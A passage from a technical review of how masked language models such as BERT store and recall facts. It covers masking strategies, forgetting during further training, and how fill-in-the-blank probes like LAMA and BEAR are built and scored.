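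Wang and colleagues also proposed two methods that need no such program. One has the model fill random gaps first and then hides the tokens it got wrong. The other hides the tokens that receive the least attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the other tokens when it builds the vector for each one. Wang and colleagues chose this method because they found that fact-bearing tokens receive relatively little attention. In the SQuAD sentences, these tokens made up 86% of the tenth of tokens with the least attention and under 1% of the tenth with the most.

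RoBERTa-large was further trained with each method on passages that state the tested facts, then scored on four kinds of probe. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Tokens hidden | SQuAD sentences | Google-RE sentences | Questions | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.4 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Random | 33.6 | 58.4 | 37.9 | 28.1 |
| Names and dates | 37.5 | 62.6 | 42.7 | 31.2 |
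| Least attended | 35.9 | 62.4 | 44.4 | 27.7 |
| Wrongly predicted | 39.7 | 63.5 | 43.6 | 29.5 |

Better masks helped in almost every case, but training on text that states the facts helped far more. Training on that text with random masks raised the Google-RE score by 34 points, and the best alternative masking method added another five. The differences between methods on the SQuAD sentences and questions are unreliable because each of those tests had only 152 items, so a lead of 6.1 points means nine more right answers. The smaller differences on Google-RE are more reliable because that test had 2,758 items.

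Some of the two new methods' advantage may also come from giving the model more gaps to fill in each pass. The random baseline hid 15% of the tokens. The new methods hid 15% from among the tokens they had picked out and then about 10% of the rest, so they could hide up to a quarter of the text.

The triples column comes closest to testing fact recall. Each probe gives only a subject and a relation, such as "Shlomo Shriki, place of birth, ___", so the model has no surrounding sentence to help it. The rise from 2.6% to 28.1% is some of the better evidence that continued masked-word training can store facts. But some of the rise comes from learning the format, since Wang and colleagues appended triples to a fifth of the training sentences and left those triples out of the test. They also don't report the score from always guessing the most common answer, so it isn't clear how many of the answers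 depended on the person named.

#### Masking by word association

Other methods find informative words by counting which words occur together. They use pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words a and b occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

*InforMask* (Sadeq, Xu and McAuley, 2022) chooses which words to mask using pointwise mutual information (PMI). "Harry" and "Potter" have a high PMI, while "the" has a low PMI with nearly every word because it occurs everywhere. The program draws 30 random sets of masks for each text, scores each set by adding up the PMI between every hidden word and every visible one, and keeps the set with the highest score. In a sentence about a duel between Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, the best single word to hide is "Voldemort", because the other names are strongly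 associated with it and help the model predict it. In practice, the program processes the text once, counts how often it chose to mask each word, and uses those frequencies as masking rates for the rest of the training. Names ended up with an average masking rate of about 25%.

Sadeq and colleagues tested InforMask against other methods by training four models from scratch for three passes each, with the same text and vocabulary. They report MRR on LAMA:

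| Masking method | T-REx | Google-RE | SQuAD | All of LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.582 | 0.396 | 0.124 | 0.549 |
| Random spans | 0.524 | 0.377 | 0.102 | 0.495 |
| Associated phrases (PMI masking) | 0.552 | 0.396 | 0.115 | 0.522 |
| InforMask | 0.627 | 0.410 | 0.133 | 0.591 |

The third method, PMI masking, uses the same statistic for a different purpose. It hides whole phrases whose words tend to occur together, so that the model can't guess a missing word from its neighbour, as in "the United ___". Here it did slightly worse than random masking. Sadeq and colleagues suggest that it neglects single-word names, and LAMA tests only single words.

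Yet PMI masking worked well in an experiment closer to the question of further training. In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) continued training T5-small, a model that reads text with gaps and writes out the missing parts, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about those passages and tested it on other questions about them. Without further training on the passages, the model answered 51.2% of the test questions exactly. The score rose to 53.5% with random masks, 55.8% with PMI masking and 56.1% with masked names. Masking names or associated phrases thus roughly doubled the gain from random masking, although all the gains were small. The high starting score suggests that the model could learn many of the test answers from the fine-tuning questions.

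The two experiments differ in the model, the amount of training and the test, and the difference in test probably matters most. T5 writes answers of any length, so it benefits from practice at producing whole names, a skill that a BERT model filling a single gap does not need. The T5 result is therefore more relevant to facts with long objects.

It is also possible to leave a model's masks partly as they are and make mistakes on informative words count for more. Sadeq, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Improvement of Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, multiplied each term of the loss by a weight w between 1 and 5:

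L = − Σ w(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x̃).

The weights and the masking rates, which range from 15% to 50%, both come from PMI. In models trained from scratch for ten passes, MRR on T-REx was 0.578 with neither change, 0.592 with the weights alone, 0.616 with the varied masking rates alone and 0.625 with both. For example, on the probe "Photosynthesis releases ___ into the Earth's atmosphere", the ordinary model's first answer was "sunlight", while the model with both changes ranked "oxygen" first.

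This method is less suited to specialist text when the vocabulary is small. Sadeq and colleagues raised the rates and weights only for words that are single tokens, and used a vocabulary of 100,000 so that most names would qualify. BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 would split many drug names into several tokens, so the model would get no extra practice on them. Putting less emphasis on function words also lowered the model's score on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, to 28.9, compared with 31.1 for the ordinary model.

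#### Current practice in medicine

Clinical ModernBERT, a full-scale specialist model from 2025, combines several of these ideas. Lee and colleagues preferentially hid medical terms such as drug names and procedure codes. They started with 30% of tokens hidden and steadily lowered the share to 15%, to make the task harder early in training. The finished model's top prediction was correct for 63.3% of hidden tokens. The figure was 48.8% without the preference for medical terms, and 58.2% with 15% of tokens hidden throughout.

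Those differences are large, but they concern only domain word prediction and are hard to interpret. Accuracy depends heavily on which words the test hides, as the gap between fact-bearing and other tokens shows, so the three figures are comparable only if all the versions were tested on the same hidden words. Lee and colleagues also tested the model on classification, retrieval and finding medical terms in text. None of these tests requires the model to recall a fact, so it is still unclear whether its masking schedule helps with that.

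### How many passes to make

More passes give the model more chances to predict each fact, but they can also damage what it already knows. Wallat and colleagues show both effects in *BERTnesia*, where they trained BERT on LAMA's own facts and then tested it on them. The training text was either a template sentence, such as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm", or the evidence, the longer passage the fact came from. For Einstein, that passage also mentions the Kingdom of Württemberg, the date and his parents. They masked either the answer every time or random tokens. The table gives P@1 as a fraction, and its last column gives the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text.

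| Training text | Hidden | Passes | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 2.12 |
| Templates | Answer | 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| Templates | Answer | 10 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 5.42 |
| Evidence | Answer | 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 3.16 |
| Evidence | Answer | 10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 6.04 |
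| Evidence | Random | 10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 4.86 |

Ten passes over the evidence with the answers masked raised the SQuAD score from 0.13 to 0.99. Ten passes over the same text with random masks raised it to only 0.25. The number of times the model had to predict each answer explains much of the gap, since it was ten with the answers masked and about one and a half with random masks.

The Google-RE score, by contrast, rose only from 0.10 to 0.17. One possible reason is that Wallat and colleagues did not shuffle the text, so every pass went through Google-RE, then T-REx, then ConceptNet and finally SQuAD. When the test began, the model had just trained on the 305 SQuAD items, but it had trained on almost 47,000 other items since the last one from Google-RE. The effect is clear after a single pass over the templates, when the Google-RE score had barely moved and the SQuAD score had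 nearly tripled.

But order can't be the whole explanation, because ten passes over the templates, in the same order, brought Google-RE to 0.96. The wording of the training text probably matters more. In the evidence for Einstein, the words after the gap almost reveal the answer, so the model can learn to fill it without using Einstein's name, which is the only clue in the probe. For ConceptNet and SQuAD, templates and evidence led to almost the same scores after ten passes, as one would expect if both kinds of training sentence were close to the probes. SQuAD's 0.99 is therefore partly due to its being last and small, and probably also to familiar wording.

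The results of Wang and colleagues support this reading. They too trained on Google-RE's snippets, with random masks, and got 58.4% on its probes, but their probes were sentences from those snippets, averaging about 27 tokens, rather than short templates. The comparison is rough because they also used a larger model. Still, training on the same kind of passage appears to make a model good at restoring the passages but poor at answering from the subject alone.

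#### What the extra passes cost

Wallat and colleagues report that ten passes over the evidence raised the loss on ordinary text by 184%. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, rose from about 8 to about 420, which makes the model nearly useless for anything except the probes.

Wallat and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, arguing that the model had to lose some of its general ability to predict words to make room for the facts. Capacity may play a part, but other models in the same paper make it doubtful that it is the main cause. When they further trained BERT with random masks on the passages of SQuAD and MS MARCO in the usual way, the loss on Wikipedia text fell, to 1.76 and 1.93. In the capacity experiment it rose to 4.86 even with random masks. A likely cause is the fixed order of the text, which ended every pass with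 thousands of short, similar sentences. Shuffling the text is easy and would remove that risk.

Ordinary further training also makes a model forget facts, even when its loss improves. After masked-word training on SQuAD's passages, BERT could no longer answer 24% of the LAMA probes it had answered before, on average over the four sets, but it could answer new ones equal to 22% of the original number. After training on the much larger MS MARCO, it lost 42% and gained 31%. Wallat and colleagues conclude that more text leads to more forgetting, because new facts displace old ones. But SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, as do much of BERT's original training text and most of LAMA's facts, while MS MARCO's come from the web at large. The kind of text, as well as the amount, could therefore explain the difference.

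It is better to track each fact separately, because the net score barely reflects this turnover. If a model loses 24% of its right answers and gains 22%, its total hardly changes, and a tester who compared only totals would conclude that training had done nothing.

Some facts that seem lost are still in the model. BERT processes text in a series of layers, and a fill-in-the-mask test normally uses only the output of the last one. Wallat and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of BERT's 12 layers. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", the tenth layer ranked "Philadelphia" first, but by the last layer it had dropped to 26th. About 18% of the T-REx facts that BERT could answer at some layer were missing at the last one. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if no layer can answer it.

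The T5 experiment of 2023 tested two ways to limit forgetting. In that case the danger came from fine-tuning on questions after the model had read the passages. The first remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered in the earlier stage:

L = L(questions) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight after training on the passages, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for filling the gaps in the passages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other remedy is to train on passages and questions together, in alternating batches. Wallat and colleagues report average improvements over the baseline of 23.4% with the penalty and 26.8% with joint training, compared with 4% to 9% for further training without either. So the model had learned considerably more from the passages than one would infer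 from its score after ordinary fine-tuning. For further training on specialist text, the equivalent of joint training would be mixing in some general text.

### What a masked model ties a fact to

When a masked model restores a fact in a sentence, it may be relying on the subject and relation or on something else in the sentence. Li and colleagues measured this with about 4.8 million examples from Wikipedia. They first had each model fill in the object of a fact with the rest of the sentence visible. Then they hid some of the other words too and recorded how far the right answer fell. The effect of a group of words is the average of

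1 / (rank with the words visible) − 1 / (rank with the words hidden),

with ranks below 100 counted as zero. In a sentence saying that Columbus died on 20 May 1506, where the date is the answer, the subject and relation are "Columbus" and "died". The words next to the gap are "died" and "was". The words most associated with the date, by PMI, might be others again. Li and colleagues hid the same number of words each time, four on average.

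| Other words hidden | Answers BERT-large restored | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Random words | 27.1% | 0.10 |
| Subject and relation | 22.1% | 0.16 |
| Most associated words | 19.0% | 0.18 |
| Words next to the gap | 2.7% | 0.41 |

Without the subject and relation, BERT's score fell only five points more than it did without randomly chosen words. Without the neighbouring words, it fell almost to zero, partly because grammar then allowed almost any kind of word in the gap. The weak effect of the subject and relation is the worrying result for anyone hoping to query such a model. Larger models, more training text and whole-word masking did not change the ranking of these effects. Whole-word masking helped BERT-large restore more answers, but the effect of the subject and relation fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

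Li and colleagues also compared this reliance with the model's later accuracy on short templates, using only facts that it had restored correctly in the Wikipedia sentence. The more a model had depended on the subject and relation in that sentence, the better it did on the templates, while dependence on neighbouring words went with lower template accuracy. For example, SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to fill longer gaps, used mainly the subject and relation to restore "Kinshasa" as the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it answered all three templates for that fact correctly. It restored "England" in a sentence about the hamlet of Drayton from the neighbouring words, and failed on the templates. These are correlations, and well-known facts might do better on both measures for some other reason. But dependence on neighbouring words also went with higher accuracy on the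 original sentences, so a model can get better at its training task in a way that doesn't improve recall.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern when they trained BERT-type models on their invented biographies. The models tended to tie a hidden word to a related word beside it instead of to the person. If someone works in "Bellevue, WA", the state abbreviation narrows down the city, and random masking leaves it visible 85% of the time when "Bellevue" is hidden, so the model rarely needs to learn that this person works there. Hiding the whole place name removes the shortcut, which may be one reason masking names and phrases helped in the T5 experiment.

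#### Asking for the fact in reverse

The choice of masks also determines which questions a model can answer. Models that predict the next word often can't supply A when given B after training on "A is B", a failure called the "reversal curse". Masked training is less prone to this, and two papers from 2026 looked into why. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary masked language models with next-word models trained to fill gaps, on four tests of reversed facts. Both kinds could answer a reversed question only if training had made them predict the entity it asks for. The models' internal vectors suggested that they had stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

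Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied masked diffusion models, a newer kind of text generator that also learns by filling in hidden tokens. They note that learning to fill "___ is B" doesn't obviously teach a model to fill "B is ___", because the gap is in a different place. They proved that in a one-layer model the two tasks share some weights, so a training step on the first also reduces the loss on the second. This is slightly at odds with the finding of separate entries, but a proof about a single layer may not apply to larger models, and in both papers the model's training included predicting A.

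Further training on a specialist corpus would therefore give lopsided results if it masked only the objects of facts. A model trained to fill the gap in "Amantadine treats ___" might well answer that probe but still be unable to name a drug that treats influenza. Random masks and name-based masks hide subjects as well as objects, so they give the model some practice in both directions.

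## Writing the probes and scoring the answers

Anyone who builds a fill-in-the-mask test has to decide where the sentences come from, which other answers to compare with the right one, and how to handle answers that take several tokens. These decisions can change BERT's score by ten points or more without any change to the model.

### Probes from real sentences

To make a corpus-sentence probe, the tester picks a term from the field, finds a sentence containing it in text the model has not trained on, and hides the term. Petroni and colleagues built LAMA's common-sense probes in much the same way. For each ConceptNet triple, they looked for a sentence containing both the subject and the object and hid the object, as in "Ravens can ___". Such short sentences show little more than the subject and the relation. Sentences from hospital notes or complaints usually contain much more, so the tester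 has to check how much the other words help the model guess the hidden term.

If the answer also appears elsewhere in the passage, as when a tester hides "influenza" in one sentence and leaves "flu" in the next, the probe partly tests copying. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, tested how well BERT picks up an answer given in its input. When they placed a sentence stating the fact in front of LAMA's template, BERT's P@1 was 69.1%, compared with 26.4% on a similar set of facts with the template alone. They then replaced the object in the sentence with a random one, for example changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. BERT gave the false answer 28.0% of the time with LAMA's templates and 56.4% with prompts tuned for the task.

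Other clues are less obvious. In the sentence "We gave her amantadine for ___ and the fever was gone by morning", the hidden word is "influenza". The tester can also hide the subject, "amantadine", as Li and colleagues did, and see how far "influenza" falls in the model's ranking. If it stays in first place, the fever was enough of a clue, and the probe measures only domain word prediction. This check is worth running on both the original and the further-trained model, because some phrases help a model predict the answer only if it has learned them.

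### Probes from a database

A database probe depends less on chance, but the tester has to choose relations that suit the format. For *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) started with 234 Wikidata relations from an earlier benchmark and removed two-thirds by hand. They dropped relations whose answers change over time, such as where a person lives, and relations too broad for one sensible template. They also dropped relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the right answers, such as what an object is made of. Medical databases can have the same gap. If a database lists only two of the five conditions a drug treats, the test will count some correct answers as errors.

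Next, the tester writes a template for each relation. The template should read naturally with every subject and object. LAMA's template "[subject] is a [object] by profession" produces "is a actor", and Shin and colleagues report that BERT got only 0.6% of that relation's probes right. Wiland and colleagues wrote three templates per relation, some of them with GPT-4's help, and had GPT-4 check samples for grammar. Wording still mattered a great deal. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the template used "governmental seat" instead of "capital".

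This sensitivity is a particular problem for before-and-after tests. Suppose the template is "[drug] is indicated for [disease]", a phrase common in medical text and rare elsewhere. Further training on medical text could raise the score by making the model better at processing this wording, even if the model learned no new facts. Using several templates, including some in plain English, makes this effect easier to detect.

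The tester should also remove triples whose subject contains the answer. A model can predict from the name alone that Apple makes the Apple Watch. Wiland and colleagues found such cases by looking for shared tokens and similar spellings. In medicine, the same filter would remove the triple linking the hepatitis B vaccine to hepatitis B.

Finally, the tester needs to record every correct answer under every common name. Wiland and colleagues criticize LAMA for counting "Denmark" as an error in "Germany shares a border with ___" because its listed answer is "Poland". However, Petroni and colleagues removed other recorded answers from the ranking, so this should happen only where the record is incomplete. Spelling variants also caused scoring errors. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first, which LAMA counted as wrong because its listed answer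 was "Labor".

*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark in 23 languages, accepted any recorded answer and any of its listed aliases. Even so, about 2% of a sample of English answers marked wrong were correct, such as "the Federal Republic of Germany" for "Germany".

### Ranking the whole vocabulary or a list of candidates

The tester can have the model rank its whole vocabulary or only a list of candidate answers, such as all the diseases in the database. Ranking the whole vocabulary is harder because the model must also predict what kind of word belongs in the gap. Further training can change how well it does this without changing which facts it holds.

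In *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) showed how large this effect can be. They further trained BERT-base on abstracts of scientific papers, mostly in physics, in rounds that each covered two new fields. After each round they tested it both ways on T-REx's facts. The table gives P@1 as a percentage of its original value.

| Rounds of further training | Whole vocabulary | Candidate list |
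|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 24.1 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 38.6 |

BERT's answers suggest that it forgot less than its scores in the first column indicate. By the end of the training, its top three completions for "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented", which often follow "is" in abstracts. The model was no longer filling the blank with a language. It did much better when it could choose only among languages.

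The second column doesn't measure memory cleanly either, because some of the surviving score may come from guessing. Ploner and colleagues note that random choice from the lists would still leave about 10% of the original score. T-REx's answers are also very unevenly distributed. The majority guess scores about 22%, while BERT's score with candidates fell from 40.5% to about 15.6%.

The same effect can also make a model appear to learn. Jiang and colleagues further trained a multilingual BERT on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned people and places from their benchmark, and its accuracy on Greek probes rose from 4.5% to 11.5%. In a sample of the original model's Greek errors, 27% were uninformative words such as "him" or "which", so some of the gain could come from just learning to put a name in the gap. Limiting answers to a candidate list would exclude that gain, so it is a better way to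 detect new facts.

Scores from choosing among the whole vocabulary are not comparable with scores from choosing among a list of candidates. Before any further training, the same BERT model scored 31.3% on T-REx with the whole vocabulary and 40.5% with candidates. Scores from candidate lists of different lengths are not comparable either, since a random guess is right 25% of the time with four candidates and 4% with 25. Whole-vocabulary scores also depend on vocabulary size, and ELMo's vocabulary has about 800,000 entries, far more than BERT's.

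The wrong answers also affect how hard a question is. "Influenza" is easier to pick from a list of broken bones than from a list of viral infections. Wording matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that in multiple-choice tests of next-word models, rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by 12% to 13%. Candidates taken from a database should therefore all be in the same style, so that everyday names aren't mixed with official ones.

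### Answers longer than one token

Allowing only single-token answers excludes many facts. Wiland and colleagues found that BERT's cased vocabulary splits 32% of the names of UN member states into several tokens. For RoBERTa, they report that 88% are split and that the single-token rule would remove 63% of LAMA's T-REx probes, including every one about musical instruments. The RoBERTa figures are probably too high, because its vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it, and common words like "piano" are single tokens when they follow a space. Tokenizing each answer inside its sentence is safer, but many drug and disease names will still need several tokens.

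#### Filling several gaps

One solution is to put several mask tokens in a row and have the model fill them all. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- The model fills all the gaps at once, without seeing its other choices. For "Barack Obama is a ___ by profession" this can give "United of president", since nothing makes the words fit together.
- The model fills the gaps from left to right and sees each word it has already chosen.
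- The model fills whichever gap it is most confident about, then looks at the remaining gaps again.

The program can also replace words in the finished answer that no longer fit. The length of the correct answer isn't given, so for English the program tries every length from one to five tokens and keeps the answer with the highest total log probability. The table gives accuracy in percent for multilingual BERT on the English probes. The last row adds corrections, updated probabilities and a search that keeps several partial answers at once.

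| Order of filling | All answers | Single-token answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Most confident first | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| Most confident first, with all additions | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

The better methods doubled accuracy on longer answers but lost more than half of the correct single-token answers. Once the model can build phrases, fluent ones start to outscore correct short answers. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the simplest method gave "Spanish" and the most elaborate gave "his own words".

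Much of the difficulty is in choosing how many masks to use. When Jiang and colleagues gave the model the right number, accuracy rose by a relative 75% on average across languages. But the number of masks is also a clue to the answer. If "Amantadine treats" is followed by exactly one mask, every disease with a name longer than one token is ruled out, which might leave only two or three options on a short candidate list. Testers who supply the right number of masks should say so and compare their results only with scores obtained in the same way.

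#### Scoring whole candidates

With a candidate list, the tester inserts each candidate in turn and computes the probability the model assigns to it, so the model doesn't have to write the answer. If a candidate has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined, and the method used can determine which candidate scores highest.

Suppose the candidates are "pain", which is one token, and "hepatitis B", which we'll treat as two. The model gives "pain" a probability of 0.25 and "hepatitis" 0.20. With "hepatitis" in place, it gives "B" a probability of 0.50.

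| Candidate | Log probabilities | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| hepatitis B | −1.61, −0.69 | −2.30 | −1.15 |

The sum ranks "pain" first, while the average ranks "hepatitis B" first. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the sum treats "hepatitis B" as having a probability of 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.10. Each extra token can only lower the sum, which puts long names at a disadvantage. The average removes that disadvantage but favors names with predictable endings. "B" is easy to guess after "hepatitis", which raises the average but is little evidence that the disease is the right one.

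Neither the sum nor the average is strictly correct for a masked model, because the number of masks gives away the answer's length. The 0.25 for "pain" assumes a one-token answer and the 0.10 for "hepatitis B" assumes a two-token answer, but the model never estimates how likely each length is. In practice, the sum has done better. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, averaging lowered overall English accuracy from 13.7% to 8.6%, and Wiland and colleagues also got better results from sums. The cleanest approach is to compare candidates of the same length. Where this isn't possible, the tester should choose one score before seeing any results.

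There is one more trap in computing the token probabilities. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) defined a score for whole sentences, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The program makes one copy of the sentence S for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the results:

PLL(S) = Σ log p(sₜ | S without sₜ).

When one piece of a split word is hidden, the other pieces stay visible and make the hidden piece easy to predict, as with random masking in training. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". The word therefore gets a high score even where it is unexpected. To fix this, they also hide the later pieces of the same word, so that the model predicts "so" without seeing the rest. Hiding all the pieces every time penalized long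 words too heavily.

This remedy works only within a single word, and "hepatitis B" is two words. The program would still leave "B" visible while the model predicts "hepatitis". If that raised the probability of "hepatitis" from 0.20 to 0.90, the sum would rise to −0.80 and "hepatitis B" would score higher than "pain" after all. For names of several words, hiding the current token and all later ones in the name would be better.

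### Hand-written, searched and trained prompts

Petroni and colleagues argued that a hand-written template gives only a lower bound on what a model has learned, since another wording might get a better answer. Other researchers therefore tried to find better prompts automatically. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) collected alternative wordings by mining text and by paraphrasing. Combining several wordings raised accuracy by about 8 points.

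AutoPrompt, the method of Shin and colleagues, searches for the words of the prompt one at a time. It uses up to 1,000 known facts for each relation, none of them in the test. The prompt begins as the subject, five placeholder tokens and the gap. For one placeholder, the program uses the model's gradients to estimate which vocabulary tokens would most increase the probability of the correct answers. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats the process. At the end, it picks the prompt that did best on facts set aside for this purpose. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training facts from the prompts. The resulting prompts are hard to read. For the position an athlete plays, the program put "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" between the name and the gap.

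OptiPrompt, from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, does without words. BERT turns every input token into a vector before processing it, so a prompt can consist of vectors that match no token at all. Zhong and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only these vectors to minimize

L = − (1/|D|) Σ log p(o | t(s)),

where D is the set of training facts for one relation, s and o are the subject and object of each fact, and t(s) is the prompt with that subject in it. The best version started from the vectors of a hand-written template. The table gives P@1 on T-REx for BERT-base, as Zhong and colleagues measured it with one prompt per relation.

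| Prompt | All relations | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 68.0 |
| Collected and paraphrased | 34.1 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 |

Optimized prompts helped most where the hand-written template was poor. For musical genre, where LAMA's template is "[subject] plays [object] music", Shin and colleagues report that AutoPrompt raised accuracy from 0.8% to 55.4%. For capitals, the obvious wording was the best of the four compared.

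Trained prompts can learn some of the answers themselves, so the large overall gains don't necessarily mean that BERT knew more than Petroni and colleagues thought. Trained prompts also make it harder to measure the effect of further training, because a prompt tuned on the original model may suit the further-trained one less well, while tuning a new prompt for each model changes the test along with the model. A specialist field may also lack 1,000 spare facts per relation for training prompts. A few hand-written templates, fixed in advance, make a fairer comparison even if the scores are lower.

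### BEAR and LM-Pub-Quiz

BEAR, the benchmark by Wiland and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It has 7,731 probes over 60 relations, and a larger version has 40,916. For each probe, the program generates one full statement per candidate, such as "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and scores it by pseudo-log-likelihood with Kauf and Ivanova's correction. In the paper's example, the statement with Kampala scores −6.2, ahead of Bandar Seri Begawan at −7.1, Thimphu at −8.4 and Buenos Aires at −9.8. The model gets credit only if the true statement scores highest.

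Scoring the full statement includes words that are the same in every version, but accuracy dropped clearly when Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens. One likely reason is that the full score also covers the reverse question, when the program hides "Uganda" and measures how well "Kampala" predicts it. The method is slow because a ten-token statement with 23 candidates needs 230 masked copies, whereas a single-gap probe needs one.

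Within each BEAR relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same one. In LAMA, "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the probes about continents, mostly because Wikidata lists many small Antarctic islands. BEAR also allows only one correct answer per probe and favours well-known subjects, which text outside Wikipedia is more likely to mention. Most of its relations have at most 25 candidate answers. The masked models scored as follows, averaged over the three templates.

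| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 21.5 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 19.9 |
| BERT-base | 109 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 16.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large (multilingual) | 561 | 14.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base (multilingual) | 279 | 11.4 |
| Random choice | – | 4.7 |

All six models did better than chance, but none got a quarter of the facts right. BERT-large has three times the parameters of BERT-base but scored only 1.5 points higher. Among next-word models, the smallest GPT-2, which is a little larger than BERT-base, scored 13.5%, and the much larger Mistral 7B scored 65.4%.

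LM-Pub-Quiz, the software that Ploner and colleagues built around this method, can run the test at regular intervals while a model trains. It can save the answer to every probe, so a researcher can see which facts the model gained and lost. It also accepts other sets of facts. A researcher in another field would supply the triples, at least one template per relation and, if needed, a list of candidates.

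Bias towards particular answers is also easier to see when each answer is correct equally often. Ploner and colleagues averaged the probabilities that models gave to six continents over all the places in the test. A perfect model would give each continent the same average. RoBERTa-base was biased towards South America and Antarctica, and it placed only 45% of the locations correctly. But a model can have a strong default answer and still recall the facts. Mistral 7B leaned strongly towards Europe when the subject was something vague like "the region", yet it was right 98% of the time when given a real place.

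Ploner and colleagues also used the software to study further training in different fields. They trained separate copies of RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 on scientific abstracts, Wikipedia articles and old books from the British Library, then compared BEAR scores by subject area. Wikipedia text helped most overall, as expected for facts taken from Wikidata. GPT-2 improved on scientific facts after training on the abstracts, which suggests that it learned from the text. But RoBERTa improved on sports facts after training on the old books, which date from about 1510 to 1900 and can hardly mention modern athletes. So a score can rise in an area where the training text is unlikely to have stated the facts, even with balanced answers and fixed candidates.

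## Checking whether a correct answer is recall or a guess

A P@1 score doesn't show whether a model recalled a fact, as RoBERTa's gain on sports facts suggests. Researchers have found several other ways a model can answer correctly, mostly by altering LAMA's probes and checking which correct answers remain. They have also found that probes miss many facts a model holds, so correcting only for lucky guesses gives a score that is too low.

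### Common answers and prompt bias

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of probes, WIKI-UNI, to measure how much LAMA's common answers raise a model's score. WIKI-UNI has the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx part, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. They tested BERT-large on both sets with the same templates.

| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
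|---|---|---|
| Probes whose correct answer is the most common one | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Probes to which BERT gave its own most common answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT gave much the same answers on both sets even though the correct answers were very different, and its accuracy fell by almost half, to 16.5%. Some of that drop may instead be because spreading the answers evenly brings in more obscure places, which BERT had read less about. Still, 16.5% is about ten times what a single fixed answer could score, so BERT was not simply repeating one.

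Hiding the subject shows which answers the model gives by default. "Steve Jobs was born in ___" becomes "___ was born in ___", and the model's probabilities for the second gap then depend only on the template. Let g(o) be the probability of answer o in that gap, and let f(o) be how often the model answers o when the subjects are included. The correlation between f and g across all the answers to a relation measures prompt bias. If it is close to 1, the subjects hardly affect which answers come up. On WIKI-UNI, it was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. But a low correlation doesn't prove recall. In the relations where it was low, Cao and colleagues found that the subject mainly helped BERT identify the type of answer to give.

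The same comparison works for a single probe:

log p(o | subject and template) − log p(o | template with the subject hidden).

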